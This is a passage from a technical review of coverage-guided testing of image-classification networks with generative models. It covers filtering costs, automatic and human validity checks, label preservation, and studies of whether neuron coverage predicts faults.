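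The table's CIFAR-10 result for CLIP must be wrong. It is listed as 20.56%, but it represents 226 of 1,800 images, which is 12.56%. The decimals match, so this may be a copying error. The CLIP results for COCO and Leaves agree with their image counts.

Missaoui and colleagues don't report how many of the new images the networks misclassified, and they leave fault detection to future work. Their results therefore support only a claim about coverage.

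### How many images the filter needs

Whether a tester can afford to filter depends mainly on how often the generator happens to produce an image that activates the target neuron. Suppose each image does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n images all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must be no more than 0.05:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
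```

If one image in 200 activates the neuron, p is 0.005 and n is 2.9957 / 0.0050125 = 597.6, so the tester needs 598 images. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

How long this takes depends on the generator. For ImageNet pictures, Maryam and colleagues measured about 21 milliseconds per image with BigGAN, a large GAN, and 1.95 seconds with Stable Diffusion, both on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Images that activate the neuron | Images needed | Time with BigGAN | Time with Stable Diffusion |
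|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1.2 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 12 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 17 hours | 67 days |

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, some of the images that activate the neuron will be invalid. If half of them are, the useful rate drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, and the tester needs 1,197 images. Second, images made from the same seed resemble one another, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Several hundred variations of one photograph are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent tries.

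The filter takes time as well. When Vekariya and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds on CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, the runs took about 40 hours with neuron coverage as the filter, six and a half days with k-multisection coverage, and 126 minutes with a measure of how far an image's last-layer features lie from the average for its class. That is 9.6 seconds per round with neuron coverage and 0.5 with the last-layer measure, so tracking every neuron can take longer than generating the image. A tester who is targeting only a few neurons can avoid most of this extra time by recording only those neurons.

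The slower filters did not lead to higher coverage. Vekariya and colleagues measured neuron coverage on the misclassified images from each run. On CIFAR-100, it was 63.10% with neuron coverage as the filter and 66.21% with the last-layer measure, compared with 44.89% for the original test images. Much of the increase may therefore come from the transformations rather than the filter. None of the 84 configurations kept every image, so the experiment can't show how much the filter contributed.

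An advantage of filtering is that the same images can cover many neurons. If each of 100 under-covered neurons responds to one image in 200, independently of the others, the tester can expect to cover about 95 of them with 598 images. About 1,500 images give a 95% chance of covering all 100. Gradient ascent would need at least one search per neuron, unless a search for one neuron happened to activate others.

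For a single rare neuron, though, gradient search takes less compute than filtering. A gradient step takes roughly as much compute as generating three images, because the program also has to work backwards through both networks. A search of 20 steps is then equivalent to generating 60 images, or 120 per success if half of the searches fail. If 1 in 200 generated images activates the neuron, filtering takes 200 images per success on average, which is not much worse. If only 1 in 10,000 does, filtering takes 10,000 images, over 80 times the compute of the search.

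The tester rarely knows p in advance but can estimate it from a trial batch of about 600 images. If a neuron stays inactive on the whole batch, its p is probably below 1 in 200. The batch can't show whether p is 1 in 1,000 or zero, so the neuron may still be reachable. The batch also covers the neurons that are easy to activate and supplies starting points for a latent-space search.

Some tools combine the two approaches. Guo and colleagues describe DeepWalk, which takes random steps through a GAN's latent space and adjusts their direction and size based on which earlier steps raised coverage. It needs no gradients, but it has no guidance toward a rarely activated neuron until an image activates that neuron, unless the tester also records the neuron's value before the ReLU.

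## Checking that the images are valid and correctly labelled

Keeping only the images that add coverage can favour invalid ones. Suppose 20% of a generator's images are invalid, and an invalid image is four times as likely as a valid one to activate an under-covered neuron because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Half of the images that pass the coverage filter will then be invalid. The neurons they activate still count as covered, although no image that the network is meant to handle has activated them. So the tester has to check the kept images before reporting any gain in coverage.

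### Coverage from invalid images

Invalid images often reach as much coverage as valid ones, as Dola, Dwyer and Soffa found in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021). They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four networks for MNIST and four for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. An automatic check classed an average of 42% of the generated images as invalid. They then computed neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage for the valid and invalid images separately. In 72% of the 96 comparisons (eight networks, three tools and four measures), the invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones.

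The outcome of a third of these comparisons was fixed in advance, because the check classed every DeepConcolic image as invalid and the coverage of its valid images was therefore zero. Without DeepConcolic, the result holds in 38 of the 64 comparisons in the published tables (59%), and in five of those both groups had zero coverage. It also varies by tool, holding in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. Group size probably contributed too, since a larger group tends to cover more. When DeepXplore altered a single rectangle, over 90% of its images for the MNIST networks were invalid.

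Dola and colleagues compared the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that *DeepXplore* made for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons by their count. The valid images covered 36 neurons, the invalid ones covered 35, and together they covered 42. A tester who skipped the validity check would therefore report 81% coverage instead of 69%.

### How the automatic checks work

Dola and colleagues check each test image with a VAE trained on the same images as the network under test. The VAE's decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. The image's score, called its *reconstruction probability*, measures how likely its original pixels are under these distributions.

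Small deviations can greatly lower this score. Suppose the decoder assigns a black background pixel a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A dark grey value of 0.3 is three standard deviations from the mean, and its density is about one ninetieth of the density at 0. If hundreds of background pixels are dark grey, the score falls sharply even though the digit is still readable.

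For comparison, Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability density for the whole image:

```
p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …
```

Both checks need a threshold below which an image counts as invalid. To set it, Dola and colleagues scored the real test images along with a second dataset of the same image size but with unrelated content. For MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. They then chose the threshold with the highest *F-measure*, which combines precision (here, the share of rejected images that are clothing) and recall (the share of clothing that the check rejects):

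```
F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose four digits score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four pictures of clothing score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Clothing rejected | Digits rejected | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

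The best of these thresholds is 0.60, so a generated digit that scores 0.55 counts as invalid. But if the highest-scoring picture of clothing had scored 0.3 instead of 0.5, a threshold of 0.35 would separate the two sets perfectly, and the same digit would count as valid. Whether a generated digit is judged valid therefore depends partly on which clothes were in the other dataset.

On the datasets used to set the threshold, the VAE check rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. For SVHN, it rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. These low error rates apply only to telling digits from clothes or animals, which is much easier than telling a readable digit from a spoiled one.

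The two checks gave different results on generated images. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the MNIST networks and under 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Dola and colleagues also note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 images, a known problem with such models. They chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on those sets do not have this problem.

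### Comparing the checks with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle, with human judgements. DAIV is their name for the VAE check of Dola and colleagues. SelfOracle also uses a VAE but needs no second dataset. It fits a gamma distribution to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester then picks an acceptable rate of false alarms and uses the distribution to find the matching error threshold. Riccio and Tonella chose a rate of 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one in 10,000 ordinary images.

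Riccio and Tonella used five test generators to make 100 images each for MNIST and SVHN, and four of the five to make 20 each for ImageNet. The MNIST and SVHN images all started as a "5" and the ImageNet images as a pizza, and the network under test misclassified every generated image. Two of the study's 220 participants looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it belonged to none. Each participant also had to pass a question with an obvious answer. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two participants disagreed about validity.

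They report that the automatic checks agreed with the human judges 78% of the time. Most of the images were valid, however, so a check that accepted everything would also have scored well. The published counts add up as follows:

| Human verdict | Images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 819 | 216 | 107 |
| Invalid | 95 | 40 | 29 |

Even these numbers make the checks look better than they are. DeepJanus, one of the five generators, draws digits as vector graphics, and its house numbers came out black and white. DAIV rejected all 76 of them and SelfOracle rejected 75, although the judges considered 46 valid. Among the remaining images, DAIV caught 10 of the 65 invalid ones and SelfOracle caught none.

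The checks perform even worse on images from generative models. The tools Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which search with a VAE or a GAN, produced 26 images that the judges called invalid, and neither check rejected any of them. A generator and a VAE trained on the same data learn many of the same low-level features, so the VAE can reconstruct the generator's mistakes. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including some the judges saw as a jumble of unrelated parts.

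The checks also rejected many valid images. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid *DeepXplore* digits, mostly because the backgrounds were no longer black. This casts doubt on Dola and colleagues' MNIST results, because some of their "invalid" images were probably readable digits.

Some testers build the validity check into the search. Dola and colleagues added a VAE's reconstruction probability to *DeepXplore*'s objective, which raised the number of valid images from 36 to 191 for the MNIST networks and from 85 to 141 for SVHN. The same VAE also judged the results, so the search may have found images that score well on the VAE but that a person would not accept as valid. Testers who do this should check the final images with a different method.

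### Which generators keep the label

An image can be valid and still show the wrong class, and neither automatic check tests for this. On SVHN, the judges considered 90% of Sinvad's images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5.

Maryam and colleagues compared how well VAEs, GANs and diffusion models preserve labels. For each model and task, they started from 100 latent vectors and used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and adds random changes. It ran for up to 250 rounds or until the classifier gave a wrong answer. Two people then judged each image, with 364 people taking part in all. With the larger of two step sizes, 100 starting vectors gave these numbers of valid images:

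| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73 (36 kept the label) | 67 (42) | 35 (12) |
| SVHN | 26 (8) | 30 (15) | 22 (4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 (4) | 22 (5) | 54 (37) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 (9) | 71 (23) | 82 (46) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 20 (15) | 86 (44) | 73 (63) |

GANs gave the most usable images for digits, and the diffusion model gave the most for photographs. Maryam and colleagues say that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their figures are 37 for diffusion and 5 for the GAN, which is about 7 times as many. The difference between the two figures is 32.

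Label preservation differed between the two ImageNet classes, even with the same generator. Among the diffusion model's valid images, 86% of the pizzas and 56% of the teddy bears kept their label. With the smaller step size, the figures were 93% and 49%. Perhaps a teddy bear can easily turn into another toy or a real animal, while few ImageNet classes resemble a pizza. A tester should measure the rate for each class separately.

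Larger steps did not clearly reduce validity or label preservation. One likely reason is that the program kept every entry of the latent vector within the range observed during the model's training. Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this limit was essential.

### Trading variety for validity

A tester can also make the generator more cautious. StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, first converts the random latent vector into a second vector w. *Truncation* moves w towards the average of all such vectors, w̄:

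```
w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)
```

When ψ is 1, the images don't change, and as ψ approaches 0, every image approaches the average one. For example, if w̄ is (0, 1), w is (2, −1) and ψ is 0.6, then w′ is (1.2, −0.2). The effect is similar to penalizing the length of the latent vector in a gradient search.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured how latent regularization affects test images. For each setting, they collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its class. The researchers measured variety by averaging LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features, over pairs of valid images.

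| ψ | MNIST, valid | MNIST, variety | CIFAR-10, valid | CIFAR-10, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

With 25 images per setting, the difference between 80% and 68% is three images and could easily be chance. The rise from 11 valid digits to 20 is less likely to be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, 92% of the images were already valid without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

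Merabishvili and colleagues did not measure coverage, and truncation may reduce it, because the average image is probably the least likely to activate a neuron that ordinary images leave inactive. Their adaptive method looks more suitable because it starts at ψ = 1 and lowers ψ for each latent vector only until the image is acceptable. On MNIST, it tried 161 latent vectors to get 15 valid images, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 took 455 to get 20. Its valid images were also the most varied. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than using no truncation. Truncation changes the image, so a coverage tester also has to measure the target neuron's activation again afterwards.

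### Where the label comes from

The more a generator changes a seed image, the less reliable the inherited label becomes. In Riccio and Tonella's study, 99% of DLFuzz's valid MNIST images kept their label, compared with 58% of Sinvad's.

A label taken from a prompt or class request is correct only if the generator follows that request. In Stable Diffusion, the *guidance scale* controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to create the starting images but 1.4 during the search. They say the lower value helps to keep the label during the search, but they also explain that lower values tie the image less closely to the prompt. The lower value may therefore have contributed to the lost labels, so a tester who relies on the prompt could try a higher one. A CLIP score, which GenFuzzer uses to filter its images, can catch some of the failures with little computation.

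People can label an image without relying on a seed or a prompt, but they also make mistakes. According to human judges, only half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images kept their label, even though DLFuzz makes only slight changes. The judges also disagreed about whether 27% of these images were valid. House-number photographs are small and blurry and often include neighbouring digits, so the judges probably misread some images whose class had not changed. Mixing in unaltered photographs with known labels would show how often this happens.

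A simulator can label the images it renders because it stores what is in each scene. DESIGNATE, a tool presented in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), uses such labels to test a network that assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. A genetic algorithm chooses the position and direction of a simulated car. The driving simulator AirSim returns a map with the correct class of each pixel, and a GAN called Pix2PixHD turns the map into a realistic street scene. The map serves as the label for that scene.

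Using the map as the label works only if the GAN draws what the map specifies. DESIGNATE scores the network by *intersection over union*, the number of correctly marked car pixels divided by the number that either the map or the network marks as car. Suppose the map has 1,000 car pixels but the GAN draws a car on only 600 of them. A perfect network marks those 600 and scores 0.6 because of the GAN's mistake. The network scored worse on DESIGNATE's images than on those from the other methods tested, including a search without a GAN, but some of that difference may come from such mistakes.

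In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that generated images may fall outside the domain or fail to match their maps. Their method, DESIGNATE, gives a high accuracy score to images it detects as irrelevant, such as a Mars scene that is 70% sky, so that the search moves away from them. Among the remaining images, a person can compare the lowest-scoring ones with their maps.

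### Mutations claimed to be provably valid

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, claim a mathematical basis for the validity of the images made by their tool DeepWalk. They picture all images of one class as a *manifold*, a continuous surface with few dimensions within the space of all possible pixel values. The validity of a set of images, α, is the share that lies on any of these surfaces. The proof rests on three assumptions:

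- The surfaces of different classes do not touch.
- The generator's input comes from a normal distribution.
- Changing the input by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance.

The first result limits validity when one latent space covers K classes. If D is the smallest distance between two surfaces and the images cover all the classes, then:

```
α ≤ exp( −(D / 2L) · √(2 ln K) )
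```

The number of classes alone doesn't make validity negligible, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that it does for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The number of classes, K, appears in the formula only inside a logarithm and a square root, so D/2L matters much more. If D/2L is 0.1, the limit is 81% for 10 classes and 69% for 1,000. If D/2L is 1, it is 12% for 10 classes and 2% for 1,000. The formula still gives a good reason to treat classes separately, as DeepWalk does.

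The second result concerns removing suspicious images. For each latent vector, the program measures how strongly the image reacts to small changes in the vector and discards the most sensitive cases. If it discards a share τ of all images, and p is the share of all images that are both discarded and invalid, the new validity is:

```
α_new = (α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)
```

Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are valid, and the program discards 100 images, 60 of them invalid. Of the remaining 900 images, 760 are valid, so validity rises from 80% to about 84%. Discarding 100 images at random would remove about 20 invalid ones and leave validity at about 80%. The improvement therefore depends on sensitive images being invalid more often than average, a premise that Yuan and colleagues take from earlier theoretical and experimental work.

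The theorem guarantees nothing about any single image. Under its definition, an image that moves from the "dog" surface to the "cat" surface still counts as valid, so a valid image's original label may no longer be correct. The first assumption is also doubtful for handwritten digits, because some are halfway between a 4 and a 9. Discarding the most sensitive images is still an easy filter, but it doesn't replace looking at the rest.

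### A checking procedure and a worked count

People are the most reliable check and also the slowest, so it makes sense to show them only the images that could matter:

1. Record the requested or inherited label with every generated image.
2. Run the images through the network under test and set aside those that activate an under-covered neuron.
3. Remove obvious failures automatically. Set the threshold using about a hundred of the generator's own images that people have judged, instead of an unrelated dataset.
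4. Mix the remaining images with unaltered real ones and show them to two people who know neither the recorded label nor the network's answer. Ask them to choose a class or "none of these".
5. Keep the images on which both people choose the same class. If it differs from the recorded label, correct the label.
6. Compute coverage again for the original test set plus the images that remain.

The rates that Maryam and colleagues measured indicate roughly how many images pass these checks. None of these studies measured how often a valid, correctly labelled image activates an under-covered neuron, so the last column is based on an assumed rate of one in 20.

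| Generator and task | Generated | Valid | Label kept | Adds coverage (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, MNIST | 1,000 | 698 | 438 | 22 |
| GAN, SVHN | 1,000 | 361 | 181 | 9 |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 621 | 425 | 21 |
| Diffusion, teddy bear | 1,000 | 943 | 529 | 26 |
| Diffusion, pizza | 1,000 | 1,000 | 863 | 43 |

Checking coverage first reduces the human work without changing the final number of images. Two people would need to make 2,000 judgements to check all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but only 100 to check the 50 that pass the coverage check. Of those 50, 21 are valid and correctly labelled. Correcting wrong labels instead of discarding the images would raise that number to about 31.

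The rates come from searches for misclassifications, which probably produce more images that no longer match their labels than a search for neuron activations would. But the table assumes that images which add coverage are as likely as any others to pass both the validity and the label check. If they are only half as likely, about 11 of the 50 CIFAR-10 images remain.

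## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The checking procedure leaves a tester with valid, correctly labelled images that activate neurons the test set had missed. These images raise coverage, but the network may classify all of them correctly, in which case they reveal no fault. The case for coverage rests on an assumption from ordinary software testing that tests which exercise more of a system find more of its faults. Since 2019 several teams have checked this assumption on neural networks, mostly with discouraging results.

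### Adding a coverage goal to an attack

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) modifies two standard attacks that alter pixels until a network errs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the network's error in small steps and limits how far any pixel may change. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The paper adds to both attacks a term, weighted between 0 and 100,000, that measures how unevenly a layer's activity is spread over its neurons. Reducing this term makes quiet neurons more active, which tends to raise neuron coverage.

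The attacks targeted eight networks: four small MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers (ResNet56 and DenseNet121) and two versions of DAVE-2, which predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. The smallest had 478 neurons and the largest 563,210. Each combination of settings produced a test set of 100 altered images, for 2,095 sets in all.

For each set they measured three things besides coverage. The first was the share of images that the network got wrong. The second was naturalness, according to FID and the Inception Score, another automatic score for generated images. The third was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, which they calculated as:

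```
evenness = −( Σ p_c · ln p_c ) / ln(number of classes)
```

Here p_c is the share of images that the network assigns to class c. With four classes, equal shares give an evenness of 1, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68. A low value means that the network assigns most of the test images to only a few classes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated each property with neuron coverage, separately for different networks, attacks and activation thresholds. They called a correlation strong if it was 0.7 or higher.

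| Property | Correlations | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of the answers | 64 | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural images and more lopsided predictions. For defects, their correlations support a weaker conclusion. Most of the 33 negative correlations are close to zero, with only ten at −0.3 or lower, and nine of the positive ones are 0.3 or higher. On ResNet56, higher coverage mostly went with more errors at thresholds above 0, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 in five of six cases. Two fully connected digit classifiers of similar design gave correlations of −0.23 and 0.76 under the same attack and threshold. Coverage therefore predicted errors poorly, but raising it did not consistently reduce the number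 found. The researchers also describe the result as a lack of correlation and say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

The weight of the coverage term had a clearer effect. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of the images with a weight of 0 and 53% with a weight of 1, and the figure fell steadily to 35% at 100,000. Some of this decline may have nothing to do with coverage, because any second goal competes with the first, and the experiments did not include an unrelated term of the same weight for comparison. The coverage term also moves all the neurons in a layer towards the same level of activity, which is different from activating one chosen neuron. It did not raise coverage in every case. On one version of DAVE-2, the altered images covered on average 16% fewer neurons than the originals at a threshold of 0.75.

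### A person detector with and without a coverage condition

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, came closer to isolating the effect of coverage. They tested YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on photographs of crowds from the CrowdHuman dataset. They made one group of test images with ordinary transformations, such as brightness changes, sharpening, flipping and cropping, and the other with Daedalus, an attack that makes the detector output many false boxes.

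An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's average precision on it was at most 60% of its value on the original (30% in a stricter version). Average precision rises when the detector finds more of the people and falls when it reports people who are not there. In most runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained the detector on the bugs from each run, producing 16 models from runs with the coverage condition and four from runs without it. The table shows the average relative improvement in precision over the original detector.

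| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images | Unaltered images | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Transformed images | Attacked images | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Attacked images | Unaltered images | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Attacked images | Attacked images | 63.50% | 67.19% |

The differences are small. In the second row, precision on attacked images rises from 28.7% to 46.0% with the coverage condition and to 46.9% without it. Each figure in the last column averages only two models. In the second row, those two improved by 58.34% and 68.58%, a gap three times as large as the difference the coverage condition seems to make.

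The experiment's design probably disadvantaged coverage in two ways. The coverage condition can only remove images from the set of bugs, so the models trained with it may have had fewer images to learn from. It also compares each image only with its own original, as CAGFuzz does, so it accepts images that activate many neurons even if the test set already activates all of them. The experiment provides no evidence that this condition helps, but it is a weaker test of choosing images that fill a gap in the whole test set's coverage.

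### Retraining on images that add coverage

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. They altered the training images with the fuzzer DeepHunter and kept the ones that the network misclassified. They then compared these images with the whole set, separating those that activated at least one new neuron from those that activated no new neurons, and retrained networks on each group.

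The groups did not differ significantly on eleven measures of the retrained networks' robustness. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if coverage had no effect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. This is weak evidence that the groups are equal, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, but it does not support coverage. The comparison also cannot show which kind of image is more likely to expose an error, because the network had misclassified every image in both groups.

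Yang and colleagues found that gradient attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter. This is unsurprising because a gradient attack is designed to cause errors, while DeepHunter picks transformations at random and filters the results.

The two kinds of tool found different errors, so the one that finds fewer can still be worth running. After retraining on images from gradient attacks, the networks did worse on DeepHunter's images than before. Yan and colleagues had suspected that the cause was transformations such as rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks cannot make. Yang and colleagues therefore limited DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels, but retraining on gradient attacks did not fix the errors this version found either. It is unclear whether the coverage filter explains the difference, because they did not run DeepHunter's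 transformations without it.

### Measuring how neurons vary together

One reply to these results is that neuron coverage measures the wrong thing. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue that a neuron is not an independent unit like a line of code, because the neurons in a layer represent features jointly. An "inactive" neuron can also influence the network's output. They propose neural coverage (NLC), which measures how the activations in each layer spread out and vary together over the whole test set.

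It uses the *covariance* of two neurons. For each image, multiply the first neuron's deviation from its own average by the second neuron's deviation from its average, then average the products over all images. The result is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

```
layer score = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|     over all i and j, including i = j
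NLC         = sum of the layer scores
```

In the four-neuron network, neurons 1 and 2 form the first layer. On images A, B and C, neuron 1 has activations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and neuron 2 has activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Neuron 2 falls by as much as neuron 1 rises, so both variances are 0.069, the covariance is −0.069, and the layer's score is 0.069. In the second layer, neuron 3 is always 0, so only the variance of neuron 4 contributes. That variance is 0.0156, and dividing it by 4 gives a layer score of 0.004. NLC is the sum of the two layer scores, 0.073.

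Adding an image D that has the same effect as A, except that neuron 3 reaches 0.6, raises the second layer's score from 0.004 to 0.022. The first layer's score would fall slightly because D repeats activations already seen there, but Yuan and colleagues update the measure only when it increases. The new total is 0.091. A second copy of D would add much less than the first.

The measure needs no activation threshold and has no maximum. It depends on scale, so multiplying a layer's activations by 10 multiplies its score by 100. The CIFAR-10 test images score 1.03 on a ResNet-50 and 404 on a VGG-16, so scores are meaningful only when compared within the same network. The total does not show which neurons are under-covered, but a tester can look for neurons whose variance is close to 0.

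### What the layer-wise measure achieved

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether more varied image sets score higher on the measure. They compared the CIFAR-10 test set with large sets made by adding faint noise to only 100 of its images. The figures for ResNet-50 show how much coverage each set adds beyond that of the training images.

| Test images | Number | Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | NLC |
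|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 2.15% | 1.03 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images | 10,000 | 2.52% | 0.05 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 | 4.54% | 0.47 |

Neuron coverage is lowest for the real test set and highest for the largest set of near-duplicates. NLC ranked the real test set above the near-duplicates in all six combinations of three image classifiers and two datasets. This difference matters when reporting coverage for generated images, because a generator can easily produce 100,000 variations on a few seeds.

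They then made adversarial images from the CIFAR-10 training set. Over 98% of these fooled the network, so a measure that reflects faults should be higher for them than for the ordinary test set. On ResNet-50, NLC rose from 1.0 for the test set to 2.4 for the CW images and 22.9 for the PGD images. Neuron coverage fell from 2.15% to 0.90% for CW and 1.43% for PGD. Neuron boundary coverage rose from 0 to 3.94% and 13.83%, so it also seemed to pass this check.

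A further check undermined this result. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but stopped before the network's answer changed. On ResNet-50, the images altered with CW still raised boundary coverage by 3.33%, although none had caused an error. The increase apparently came from the alteration itself. Generated images that push neurons beyond their training range are therefore not a sign of faults.

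The last experiment used each measure as the filter in a fuzzing loop for ResNet-50. The loop applied transformations such as rotation, blurring and changes of style, and ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, misclassified | ImageNet, misclassified | ImageNet, different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 | 595 classes |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 | 672 classes |
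| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 | 732 classes |

With boundary coverage as the filter, the loop kept only ten images on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. With k-multisection coverage it kept none.

NLC clearly leads in misclassified images, but its lead is smaller when counting different wrong answers. On ImageNet, neuron coverage produced a third as many errors as NLC but 92% as many different wrong answers. The first row is not a fair baseline, because the loop without a filter skipped the validity check that the others had to pass.

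That check may not have been strict enough for the other rows. In the printed algorithm, it compares each image only with its immediate seed, so changes can build up over several rounds, as in CAGFuzz. NLC accepted an image in every round. Since unusual activations raise the covariances most, the NLC filter probably favours heavily altered images, which are more likely to be misclassified whether or not they are fair tests. However, Yuan and colleagues report the best naturalness scores for the NLC images, with an FID of 168 on CIFAR-10, compared with 186 for the unfiltered ones (lower is better). These automatic scores do not measure whether the images kept their labels.

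Unlike neuron coverage, the layer-wise measure can distinguish variety from repetition. The fuzzing results suggest that using it also finds more errors, but the difference could shrink if the baseline had the same validity check.

### Invalid images as the explanation

Another reply is that the problem lies in the test images. If invalid images reach as much coverage as valid ones, as Dola and colleagues found for several tools, then a coverage figure for unchecked images combines the two, and its correlation with faults may mean little. This fits Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that raising coverage usually made the images less natural.

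Invalid images do not explain their main result, that attacks succeeded less often with the coverage term. An unreadable image is normally more likely to be misclassified, so if the coverage term had spoiled many images, the attacks should have succeeded more often. Removing invalid images would also not by itself make coverage a good guide to faults. Dola and colleagues showed that validity changes the coverage figure, but this does not show that coverage from valid images predicts faults.

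### Where the dispute stands

A survey by Guo and colleagues (2025) lists 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, published between 2019 and May 2025. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on natural images, and attributed the success of high-coverage test sets to the adversarial methods used to produce them. Yan and colleagues (2024) used test sets of equal size, which removes the advantage of larger sets, and found that neuron-based coverage rose with the number of classes in the set but not with the share of adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found some correlations between coverage and errors, but these changed with the dataset, test set size and kind of transformation.

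*Surprise coverage*, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images, has detected errors better in some of these studies, but it responds only weakly to the variety of classes. According to the survey, the older measures have trouble detecting errors and reflecting class variety at the same time.

The evidence is thinner for generated images. Guo and colleagues count eight papers on what coverage guidance contributes to test generation, but still describe its effect as insufficiently explored. They recommend measures tied to the purpose of the test, including some based on the network's inputs and outputs instead of its neurons.

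### Covering combinations of latent factors

Coverage can instead be measured over a generator's latent vector, which describes an image in a few numbers. *Input Distribution Coverage* (2022) measures how many combinations of latent factors a test set contains, and *CIT4DNN* (2024) generates images to supply such combinations. Both borrow from combinatorial testing, a method for software with many settings. Failures in such software often need only two or three settings to coincide, so a tester can cover all pairs or triples without trying every full combination.

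Suppose a digit generator has three latent factors that control slant, thickness and size, and the tester divides each into a low half (L) and a high half (H). There are eight full combinations. Each of the three pairs of factors has four combinations (LL, LH, HL and HH), which makes 12 two-way combinations in all. Take a test set whose images fall into only three of the eight groups:

| Slant, thickness, size | Slant and thickness | Slant and size | Thickness and size |
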